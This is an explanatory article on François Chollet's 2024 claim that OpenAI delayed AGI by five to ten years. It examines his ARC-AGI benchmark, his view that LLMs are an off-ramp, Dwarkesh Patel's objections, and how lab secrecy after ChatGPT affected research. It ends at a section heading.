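# François Chollet's claim that OpenAI set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years

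## What Chollet said, and when

François Chollet is a French software engineer and AI researcher. He wrote Keras, a popular programming library for building neural networks, and designed ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that measure how well a machine handles unfamiliar problems. In June 2024 he said that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the breadth of human intelligence, by roughly five to ten years. He said it had done so by leading the top laboratories to stop publishing their research and by setting off a rush into large language models (LLMs), the kind of system that ChatGPT runs on and that he regarded as a detour.

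Chollet made the remark to Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast released on 11 June 2024. On the same day, he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a competition offering more than a million dollars for solving ARC-AGI. ARC Prize (2024) confirmed the date in an update of 12 June, which put the launch "just over 24 hours" earlier, and Patel told his listeners that the prize was starting that day.

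Keumars Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted the remark more than two years later, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, published by the technology site TechRadar on 3 October 2026. Nine days later, Taylor Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, described it as a 2024 comment that had "recirculated widely" that month. Voss gave the correct year but placed Chollet at Google, which he had left almost two years earlier.

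The field has changed a lot since Chollet made the claim. The strongest public models then were of the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, was still three months away. His later forecasts are separate from what he said that day.

### The transcript and the headlines

TechRadar's headline quotes Chollet as saying "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". In Patel's transcript, he puts the delay at "quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". The headline keeps the number but drops "quite a few years", "probably" and "like", which made it a loose estimate. It also presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's "overindulgence in large language models" and leaves out his complaint about secrecy.

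Something similar had happened in 2024. Benzinga's *Google Engineer Says Sam Altman-Led OpenAI Set Back AI Research Progress* quoted the hedged sentence in its text, but its headline gave "5-10 Years" without the hedge and changed progress towards AGI to progress in AI research. The two differ because a field can advance quickly on LLMs without getting nearer to AGI, and Chollet thought something close to that had happened.

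Nothing else in the conversation supports the number. A little over an hour in, Knoop brought up closed publication while explaining why he thought ARC-AGI would need new ideas. He complained that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and Google's on its Gemini model contained no technical detail. He argued that open sharing had given the field the transformer (the neural-network design that LLMs are built on) and then LLMs themselves. Chollet agreed. He said that four years earlier the labs had published all their best results, and that OpenAI then "single-handedly changed the game". He gave his estimate immediately afterwards, followed by his two reasons.

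Chollet said LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and that he saw them as "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI". He estimated that a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 and 2016 than in 2024, but said progress was faster then because they were exploring more directions. Patel did not ask how Chollet had arrived at five to ten years. He then wondered how hard anyone had tried to get the current models to solve the puzzles.

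Chollet's figure of five to ten years was an offhand estimate. He gave it while agreeing with a colleague's complaint, and he offered no method that anyone could check. He may still have meant it, and he had thought about other parts of the argument for years. But readers who see the figure in a headline will probably assume that somebody calculated it.

### Chollet's career and interests

Chollet joined Google in 2015, shortly after he released the Keras software library. In 2019 he published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and with it the first ARC-AGI puzzles. When he left Google in November 2024, two of its executives, Jia and Amatriain (2024), wrote in *Farewell and thank you for the continued partnership, Francois Chollet!* that Keras had more than two million users and played a part in Waymo's self-driving cars and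 the recommendations on YouTube, Netflix and Spotify. At the time of the podcast, he therefore worked for one of OpenAI's main rivals. Nothing in the interview suggests that he was speaking for Google, and Knoop's complaint about the Gemini paper was aimed at Google.

In January 2025 he and Knoop launched a laboratory called Ndea, which has a team of 15. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs Ndea, says in its profile *Ndea* that the lab's first goal is to merge deep learning with program synthesis. Deep learning is the training of large neural networks, including LLMs. Program synthesis means searching among possible programs for a short one that reproduces a set of examples. The ARC Prize became a nonprofit foundation in 2025, and Chollet lists himself on his website as co-founder of both Ndea and the foundation.

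He therefore has a stake in the answer. If LLMs turn out to be enough for AGI, the bet on which he founded Ndea loses much of its point. The prize already gave him an interest in 2024. Its organisers wanted to draw researchers towards new ideas, and they required winners to put their methods and code in the public domain, which they explained as a counterweight to closed research at the leading labs. The prize was meant to correct the two faults he found with OpenAI, secrecy and the pull of LLMs, and he named them on the day it opened.

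Chollet's ventures are a reason to discount his claim, though probably not by much. He launched Ndea seven months after the remark, and ARC Prize reported that he volunteered his time on the 2024 competition. He told Patel he had been saying for many years that scaling up deep learning would keep producing gains but would not lead to AGI. It seems more likely that this conviction led to the ventures than that the ventures led to the conviction. Relations with OpenAI were not hostile either. Before the end of 2024, the ARC Prize team had tested the company's o3 model in partnership with it and appeared on the livestream that announced the model.

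A later comment by Chollet doesn't fit well with what he said on the podcast. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when Ndea launched, he said "every frontier AI lab" was exploring program synthesis. Seven months earlier, he had complained that everyone was "just doing LLMs". The labs may have changed course in between, or he may have exaggerated the earlier line for effect. Either way, it is a reason not to rely heavily on his exact words.

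### What the terms mean

An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text. During training, it processes a huge quantity of writing and repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and, in newer models, to reason before answering.

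The period Chollet was complaining about began "four years ago", at about the time of GPT-3. OpenAI released that model in 2020 with a long paper on how it had built and tested it. In 2021 it released Codex, which writes computer code, and DALL-E, which makes pictures from descriptions. Early in 2022 it released InstructGPT, a set of models adapted from GPT-3 with the help of human raters to follow instructions better. In November 2022 it made a model of this line available to the public as a free chatbot, ChatGPT. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. It was much more capable than GPT-3, and this time OpenAI withheld the model's size, design and training data.

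AGI has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition affects the argument. The ARC Prize Foundation, following Chollet, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition emphasizes learning, so a program that plays a thousand games superbly does not qualify if it needs a million rounds of practice to learn the next one. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI by output, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

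A system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI and fail Chollet's. He accepted something like this on the podcast, where he granted that memorisation could automate almost any task as long as the task did not change. OpenAI might therefore have brought AGI nearer by its own definition while delaying it by his. His claim should first be tested against his own definition, since that is the one he had in mind.

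### The argument in four claims

Chollet's few sentences contain four claims, which are easier to assess apart:

1. The closure claim: OpenAI caused the leading labs to stop publishing their frontier research.
2. The rush claim: OpenAI caused people and money to pour into LLMs and away from other approaches.
3. The off-ramp claim: LLMs do not lead to AGI.
4. The delay claim: the closure and the rush together cost the field five to ten years.

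The rush claim is partly about history, namely where researchers and investors went and why. Whether the rush did any harm depends on the off-ramp claim. If LLMs do lead to AGI, the rush of people and money that Chollet deplored brought AGI closer. LLMs could also be a necessary component that drew more than its share of the effort. In that case the rush both helped and hurt, and it is not obvious which effect was larger. Chollet leaned toward this middle view at times, as when he told Patel that any system that did well on ARC-AGI would probably have to borrow from LLMs.

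The closure claim doesn't depend on the off-ramp claim, since secrecy can slow research whichever approach to AGI is right. But it is hard to hold both claims at full strength, because Knoop's examples of secrecy were both papers about LLMs. If LLMs are an off-ramp, better recipes for building them would have done little for AGI, so keeping those recipes secret did little damage to it. If LLMs do lead to AGI, the secrecy did more damage, but the rush into LLMs helped.

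Chollet has a partial reply, because closed labs withhold more than recipes. He said on the podcast that the big labs had tried ARC-AGI, got bad results and published nothing. Publishing those failures might have led some researchers to try other approaches. Labs that keep their LLM work secret could also become secretive about their other research.

In both the closure claim and the rush claim, Chollet blamed OpenAI, using the word "single-handedly". But Google had invented the transformer and was building its own LLMs. If another company would have released a successful chatbot a year or two later and then stopped publishing, most of the change would have happened anyway, and OpenAI would be responsible only for making it happen sooner.

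Chollet's five to ten years is the difference between when AGI will arrive and when it would have arrived had OpenAI acted differently. Nobody can observe the second date, and the first was still in the future when he spoke. ChatGPT had then been out for eighteen months and GPT-4 for fifteen, so the figure cannot have been a count of time already lost. It must include a guess about how long the field would take to recover.

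The delay claim is also the most open to doubt of the four, because the other three could be true whether the delay was one year or thirty. Chollet did not say how much of the delay came from secrecy and how much from the rush into LLMs. If the off-ramp claim is false, only the delay from secrecy remains, which he never estimated, and any progress gained from the rush would have to be subtracted from it.

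## Why Chollet thought language models would not lead to AGI

Chollet developed most of his reasons for calling LLMs an off-ramp before the rush into LLMs began. He published them in November 2019, the year before GPT-3, and applied them to LLMs on the podcast in June 2024.

Chollet argued that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which is different from having many skills. In his view, LLMs acquire skills by storing patterns and small programs from their training data. A bigger LLM stores more of them, but none can store everything it would need, because the world keeps changing. He concluded that an LLM can become more useful without becoming more intelligent, and that AGI will need a system that can build a new program for a new problem. As evidence, he pointed to ARC-AGI, whose puzzles most people found easy and most LLMs failed.

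### Skill and intelligence

Chollet used chess as his model case. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell noted that chess involves planning, reasoning, perception and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed that a machine would need all of these to play well. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, mostly by searching through possible moves. Chollet (2019) wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the researchers had learned how to build a chess machine but almost nothing about human thought. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game. A machine's skill at chess doesn't show that it is good at learning, because it may have acquired that skill in another way.

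He described two such routes and called both "buying" skill. Engineers can write their own knowledge of the task into the program, or they can supply so much training data that the program has little left to work out. For example, a program could look up the most similar situation in a table of recorded play and repeat the action stored there. With enough recorded play it would master any video game, but it would be useless as soon as someone changed the rules. Chollet thought OpenAI had done something similar with OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

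He also graded systems by how far they can generalize beyond what they have seen. Local generalization means handling new instances of a familiar task, such as recognizing a cat in a new photograph. Broad generalization covers a whole domain, including situations the builders did not foresee; his example was a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new kinds of task, and he knew of no examples outside biology. In 2019 he put deep learning at the local level. Five years later he told Patel that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessor but "the same degree of generalization".

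### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, his formula is:

> intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

The average gives more weight to tasks that matter more to whoever is measuring. Skill is the score that the system's finished solution gets on new instances of the task. Chollet expresses the other terms as amounts of information, which he measures by the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task.

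- Priors are the share of that solution already present in the system before training. A chess program with the standard openings written into it has high priors for chess. Knowledge that has no bearing on the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives during training and has not yet absorbed. If a quick learner gets all it needs from ten lessons and a slow one needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten lessons for the quick learner and a hundred for the slow one.
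- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing after training. More exactly, it is what someone would have to add if they already had the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. It runs from 0 to 1. A task with a difficulty of 0 contributes nothing to the score, because the training gave the answer away.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.4 of experience and the second needs 0.9. The first scores (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1, and the second scores (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. By this measure, the first system is twice as intelligent as the second on this task, even though they are equally skilled at it.

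Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line, each labelled true or false. In the training data, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The test point, −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. The shortest program that fits the training data can therefore leave out information needed for new cases.

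The formula gives an LLM little credit for a high score on anything that resembles its training data. More data raises the model's skill, but also its priors or experience, so the ratio may not improve. Nobody can calculate the formula's value for a real system, because no general method can find the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet hoped only for approximations, and he designed ARC-AGI as a practical substitute.

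The paper also separates the system that learns from what it produces. For a network that plays a game, Chollet treats the training procedure as the intelligent system and the finished network as its product, a frozen "skill program". On this reading, ChatGPT answering a question is the product of a learning process that has already ended. Chollet similarly told Patel that an LLM in ordinary use is frozen and learns nothing on the fly. Its parameters are indeed fixed, but Patel pressed him on whether an LLM can still learn from examples in its prompt.

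Chollet wrote that many other definitions of intelligence could be valid. He wanted his to point researchers towards flexible systems. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, one speaker doubts that efficient learning accounts for everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

### What an ARC puzzle asks for

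Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the version in use in 2024, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. The solver gets a new input and must draw the output exactly, choosing the grid's size and the colour of every cell. Grids have up to 30 rows and columns and up to ten colours. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 200 secret so that nobody could prepare for them.

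He also tried to limit what a solver needs to know. The puzzles assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: an understanding that objects hold together and persist, an understanding that some things pursue goals, and a grasp of basic counting and geometry. They contain no words, arrows or other symbols that people have to be taught.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a tiny example, in which numbers stand for colours and 0 is the background:

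```
             input      output

Example 1    1 0        1 1
             0 0        1 1

Example 2    0 0        4 4
             4 0        4 4

Example 3    0 0        6 6
             6 0        6 6

Test         0 0        ? ?
             0 8        ? ?
```

The answer is a block of 8s. The rule is to find the one colour that isn't background and fill the grid with it.

A solver that had only memorised the three examples would fail, because colour 8 appears in none of them and none of their inputs has a coloured cell in the bottom right corner. It would return a block of 1s, 4s or 6s, depending on which example it matched to the new grid. A solver that already had a program for "fill the grid with the odd colour out" would succeed by recognising the pattern and running that program on the new grid. Chollet calls this fetching, and he believed it was all that LLMs did.

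A solver without that program has to build it, which Chollet calls program synthesis. It might start with a few basic operations, such as rotating the grid, mirroring it, picking out a colour and filling an area. Rotating fails on the first example. Filling with 1s fits the first but fails on the second. "Pick out the colour that isn't 0, then fill the grid with it" fits all three, so the solver stops searching and applies it to the test grid.

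The example is so simple that a stored program could probably solve it. The real puzzles combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one, the solver must extend a diagonal line until it hits a red obstacle and then make the line bounce off. In another, the solver must count the shapes in a grid and return the most common one. Chollet claimed that LLMs knew the ideas behind such rules but could not combine them on the spot.

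He thought the standard tests of reasoning did not measure this difference. Patel offered a problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions: in a class of 30, a fifth are twelve, a third are thirteen and a tenth are eleven, so how many are some other age? Chollet answered that a model could solve it by finding the right template in memory and putting in the numbers. His own example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. He said LLMs could manage shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, although nine is no harder for anyone who knows the general method. JWS, a fellow sceptic of LLMs, doubted this claim at first but then reported in a forum post, *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* (2024), that it was true.

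The ARC results available in June 2024 fit his argument. Chollet said that average people scored about 85%, although Patel pointed out that they had been online workers and might not be typical. GPT-3 had scored zero. According to ARC Prize, simply prompting an LLM gave less than 5%, and training one further on millions of artificial puzzles gave about 10%. Patel suggested that the models might have trouble seeing a grid in a string of numbers. Chollet replied that the difficulty was the novelty of the puzzles. An LLM trained on some of them could solve small variations, he said, so it could evidently read the grids.

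Jack Cole, an independent competitor, had reached about 34% with a very small LLM by training it further on each test puzzle's own examples just before it answered. Chollet said the score dropped to 1 or 2% without that step, and he took this as support for his view that LLMs lacked adaptation. But Cole had added adaptation to an LLM, and Chollet himself described the method as "effectively a form of program synthesis". His case was therefore much weaker against LLMs used as part of a larger system than against LLMs whose weights stay fixed while they work.

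### Gradient descent and program search

Chollet preferred an alternative because of how each kind of system learns. Gradient descent trains a neural network through repeated small adjustments. It calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, rather than guessing, so it uses computing power efficiently. This produces a smooth curve fitted to the data, and Chollet argued that such a curve can be trusted only near the points it was fitted to. The developer therefore needs examples from across the full range of situations the model must handle.

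Program search works with exact instructions. Changing one instruction can make the output completely wrong, and the error doesn't show which change would have been better, so the search has to try one combination after another until something fits. It can succeed with only one or two examples, because a short program that reproduces them has often captured the rule. Its weakness is that the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the program. People who tackled ARC this way typically used 100 to 200 basic operations. With 100 operations in a simple chain, there are 10,000 programs of two steps, a million of three and ten billion of five.

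In the 2025 edition of his textbook, Deep Learning with Python, Chollet writes that a neural network needs a massive amount of data to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and must be completely retrained to sort ten. A few lines of ordinary code will sort a list of any length. But a programmer could write thousands of lines of rules for recognising handwritten digits and still do worse than a small network.

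Since each method is strong where the other is weak, he proposed combining them. Program search would form the outer structure. At each step, one neural network would suggest which operation to try next, and another would estimate whether the partial program was promising or the search should back up. Some of the building blocks could themselves be neural networks. Mathematicians search for proofs in a similar way, using intuition to choose which steps to try and then checking each one exactly. Chollet's textbook cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a similar early system because it used trained networks to guide a search algorithm that engineers had written by hand.

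On the podcast he also placed the existing ARC methods on a single scale, from Cole's LLM, which had millions of building blocks and combined them in shallow ways, to program search, which had a couple of hundred and combined them deeply. He expected the best results somewhere in between. Although he called LLMs an "off-ramp", his own plan needed something like one to supply the building blocks and the intuition.

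### Patel's objections

Patel said afterwards that he had been playing devil's advocate, but he found most of the weak points in Chollet's argument. His first example was Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers that did not appear in the training data of Google's Gemini 1.5 model. When Google gave the model a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang, it could translate into the language. Patel took this as proof that large-scale training makes a model better at learning new things. Chollet replied that if so, LLMs would do well on ARC, which is far simpler than a language. He assumed that Gemini had reused a suitable template from its vast training data.

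*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), a University of Amsterdam study of the same language three months later, found that almost all of the improvement came from the book's translated example sentences and almost none from its explanations of grammar. The researchers got comparable results by training an ordinary translation model. This weakens Patel's account of a model learning a language's rules by reading a grammar. It doesn't establish Chollet's account either, since ARC also requires working from a set of example pairs to a new case. JWS, who sided with Chollet on most points, could not say who had won this exchange.

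Patel then asked why larger models need fewer examples to learn something. Chollet said that they have more reusable building blocks, and that this helps only while new material resembles the old. He did not mention it on the podcast, but his formula for intelligence also treats building blocks that help with a task as priors, so a model that learns faster because it already knows more does not score as more intelligent. This is consistent, but it won't satisfy anyone who mainly wants to know what the model can do. Patel added that people also need years of practice at school before they can do algebra. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs memory to work with, but said that people are not limited to memory.

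Patel's more fundamental objection concerned compression. A small network trained on a certain kind of arithmetic first memorizes the answers and later, if training continues, switches to a general rule, a process known as grokking. Patel argued that a large model under pressure to store knowledge compactly should do the same at higher levels, finding rules that cover many skills and eventually something like general intelligence. Chollet accepted nearly all of this, including that compression produces generalization and that LLMs have some. But he said the process was "intrinsically limited", because the model is a curve and a curve can only generalize locally.

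This is the weakest step in his case, because he asserted the limit without proving it. When Patel suggested that the middle layers of an LLM might already be carrying out a kind of program search, Chollet answered "Possibly. Why not?" and fell back on the ARC scores. His textbook concedes that a smooth function can imitate exact programs to some extent. The 2019 paper had also left open the possibility that methods derived from deep learning would one day generalize more strongly. The paper's example of the points on a line, where the most compressed rule failed, is a better answer to Patel. On the podcast, however, Chollet said almost the opposite, that the shortest program generalizes best. The two statements are compatible if compression helps within a familiar task and can hurt when the task changes, but he did not draw that distinction for Patel.

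Patel's last major objection was that his friends in the field, who agreed that scale alone would not be enough, expected to add deliberate reasoning within a couple of years through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many lines of reasoning and training strengthens those that end in correct answers. His friends thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet said it was an empirical question, but his intuition was that building the memory was the easy part, since it took only more data, and that the reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part".

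Later results supported this objection more than Patel's others. In December 2024, six months after the podcast, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*.

### What would have changed his mind

Patel asked Chollet more than once what evidence would persuade him. His general answer was "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. He said he would apply the same standard to any kind of AI.

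Patel asked more specifically whether AI would be on track for AGI if a model that handled both images and text scored 80% on ARC within a year. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said. He added that he would want the model to be trained only on core knowledge, then relaxed this to training that had not tried to anticipate the test. He would allow a model to write and run code, but he considered it cheating to generate millions of imitation puzzles in the hope that some would match the real ones. He also said that solving ARC would be a huge milestone, though not necessarily AGI in itself.

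These were fair conditions for a sceptic to commit to in public, but they are hard to apply. An outsider can't judge whether a task is new to a model without knowing what the model was trained on, and the leading labs had stopped publishing that. Chollet saw part of the problem, which was that the public ARC puzzles were on GitHub, a code-sharing site whose contents the labs use to train their models. The secrecy he blamed on OpenAI therefore made it harder for anyone, including him, to tell whether he was wrong about LLMs.

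Chollet set no limit on cost when he spoke to Patel. His formula measures information and leaves out computing power, which the 2019 paper mentions only as one of several things a later definition might include. He later gave o3's cost as one reason for not considering it equal to a human, which fits his general emphasis on efficiency.

A high score also might not show what Chollet wanted it to, because a solver gets credit for the right output grid whether or not it could use the rule again elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related cases. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else, and he listed this as a weakness. He called his claims about what a solution would mean "highly speculative" and said they might prove wrong, as Newell's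 hopes for chess had.

### Definitions and predictions

Some of Chollet's argument is true by definition. If intelligence means efficiency at learning, then adding skills by adding data does not by itself add intelligence. No experiment could show otherwise, though people can reject the definition as unhelpful. This irritated Patel midway through the interview, when he complained that Chollet called the same ability skill in a person and memorization in an LLM. Chollet came close to arguing in a circle when he said that interpolation wasn't enough to handle every kind of novelty because "if it were, then LLMs would be AGI". He avoided circularity by using ARC to turn the definition into a prediction that could fail.

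Chollet's claim that no store of knowledge can ever be large enough is a claim about how unpredictable the world is. JWS considered it the root of the disagreement, and believed Chollet would have far more faith in scaling if he thought the world was more predictable. Chollet mostly cited everyday experience as evidence. He said that a self-driving car trained in the San Francisco area would fail in New York, and that a manager would notice on the first day if a programmer were really an LLM. Yet when Patel asked whether most jobs were stable enough for memory to handle, Chollet answered "potentially". If most jobs are that stable, novelty matters less in practice than he suggested.

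Chollet's claim that LLMs could not build new programs was also empirical, and in June 2024 he had reasonable evidence for it. But even if it was correct, modifying an LLM might give it that ability. His view that LLMs were an off-ramp therefore also depended on reasoning being very hard to add, and he offered Patel only an intuition for that.

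## Did OpenAI end open publication, and did that slow research?

OpenAI did a lot to end open publication at the leading labs, mainly by releasing ChatGPT. Google began holding back papers in February 2023, a month before OpenAI published the GPT-4 report that Knoop complained about. The effect on the speed of research is harder to measure. Secrecy has delayed outsiders, but in the case with the clearest dates, a rival lab published a method much like the secret one about four months later.

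### What the labs disclosed

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They described its design and training in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and OpenAI used it a year later for the first GPT model.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it published a paper on GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but kept the model and sold access to it. Chollet's memory that the labs shared everything in 2020 is therefore roughly right about methods and results, but wrong about the models.

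The table shows what developers disclosed about some of the main models.

| Date | Model and developer | Parameters | Training data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | 1.5 billion | Described | Released in stages |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | 175 billion | Sources and proportions listed | Withheld |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM, Google | 540 billion | Sources and proportions listed | Withheld |
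| Feb 2023 | LLaMA, Meta | 65 billion | Sources and proportions listed | Given to researchers, then leaked |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | Withheld | Public and licensed data, no details | Withheld |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2, Google | Withheld | Broad types only | Withheld |
| Jan 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | 671 billion | Described in part | Released |

OpenAI's biggest step towards secrecy was its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report confirmed what a competitor could have guessed, that GPT-4 was a transformer trained to predict text using public and licensed data, then refined with human feedback. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for giving no further details about the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

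OpenAI was more forthcoming about how it had planned the training. It trained much smaller models in the same way, measured their errors and fitted a curve:

> L = aC^b + c

L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the error that remains however much computing power is added. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. But it left out the values of the constants and scaled the graph so that GPT-4's computing power equaled 1. Readers learned that such forecasts work, but they could not tell how much computing power GPT-4 had taken. Knoop exaggerated only slightly in complaining that the paper had no technical detail.

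A day after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that safety was not yet as important as competition of the two reasons, but would become more important as models grew more powerful. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had given up the openness it promised at its founding in 2015, Sutskever answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." Some observers suspected that OpenAI also feared copyright suits over its training data. Sutskever said that training data is technology, and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters.

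### Whether the other labs followed OpenAI

In February 2023 Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told his research staff to hold off on sharing their work outside the company. Until then he had run the department rather like a university. According to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post story from that May, he explained that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Fox Business reported in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* that researchers could now publish only after Google had had a chance to use their findings in its products.

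Dean was reacting to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had built partly on Google's published work. He spoke a month before OpenAI published its report on GPT-4, so Google cannot have been copying the secrecy of that report. OpenAI did set off the change at Google, but a successful chatbot from any other company that read Google's papers would have given Dean the same reason. The change took little more than a year. Google gave the size and design of its PaLM model in full in April 2022, and in May 2023 it stated that it was withholding both for PaLM 2.

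Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, withheld research for a different reason. Six days before the GPT-4 report came out, it said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in that area.

Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 when Google merged its main AI teams, later tightened its publication rules again. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said they could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers now, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The Financial Times connected the new rules to investors' concern that Google had lost its early lead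 to companies such as OpenAI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

Meta stayed open for longer. In July 2024, a month after Chollet complained of a "complete closing down" of frontier publishing, Meta released its Llama 3.1 models with a paper of about ninety pages on how it had built them. Chollet's phrase was therefore too strong when he used it. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing safety.

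The best measure of how much companies disclose is an index by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, who have scored AI developers on 100 indicators since 2023. The December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports an average of 41 out of 100, 17 points lower than in 2024 but 4 points higher than in 2023. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), puts the average at 40 and finds that companies disclose least about their training data and computing power. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points. Google and OpenAI were among six companies that scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

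These scores are weak evidence of OpenAI's effect. The researchers published their first edition in October 2023, so they have no scores from before GPT-4. In 2025 they made several indicators harder and added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score, so part of the fall reflects a harder test and a different group of companies.

Differences between companies are more informative. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31, while IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's example forced everyone else to follow. But IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, so it has less to lose by being open.

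OpenAI probably made the leading labs more secretive sooner than they would have been otherwise. "Single-handedly" gives it too much blame, since Google was protecting its business and Anthropic had its own reasons.

### What secrecy costs, and how ideas get out

Labs that do not share results repeat each other's work. If five labs each test the same twenty ideas, they run a hundred experiments when twenty might have been enough. Because most new ideas fail, much of this waste comes from unreported failures.

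Researchers have always preferred to publish successes, but a company has extra reasons to withhold bad results. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former DeepMind researchers said the lab had held back both work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. This kind of secrecy supports Chollet's argument most, because it can hide the limits of LLMs.

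Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding uses that the inventors did not pursue. *Attention Is All You Need* tested the transformer mainly on translation, and OpenAI turned it into GPT. If Google had kept the transformer to itself, somebody else would have had to invent it or something similar. Dean restricted publication because it was helping a competitor, which is good evidence that publication speeds up other labs. The head of Iris.ai, a start-up, argued in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation, though start-ups have an interest in free research from Google.

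Chollet and Knoop did not discuss the argument that secrecy helps fund research. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, and investors would be less willing to pay for it if competitors could copy the result immediately. Some of the research that labs now keep secret might never have happened if they had been required to publish it, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

Ideas also spread without publication, because researchers who change jobs remember what worked and what didn't, even if they take no documents with them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and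 was a leader of Google's Gemini project, moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind had trouble keeping staff around the time it tightened its publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive to people who care about research. If so, DeepMind's secrecy helped its knowledge reach rivals. But staff moves mostly spread ideas among a few rich companies and well-funded start-ups. They do little for university groups and independent researchers, the people Chollet and Knoop hoped would solve ARC.

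### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

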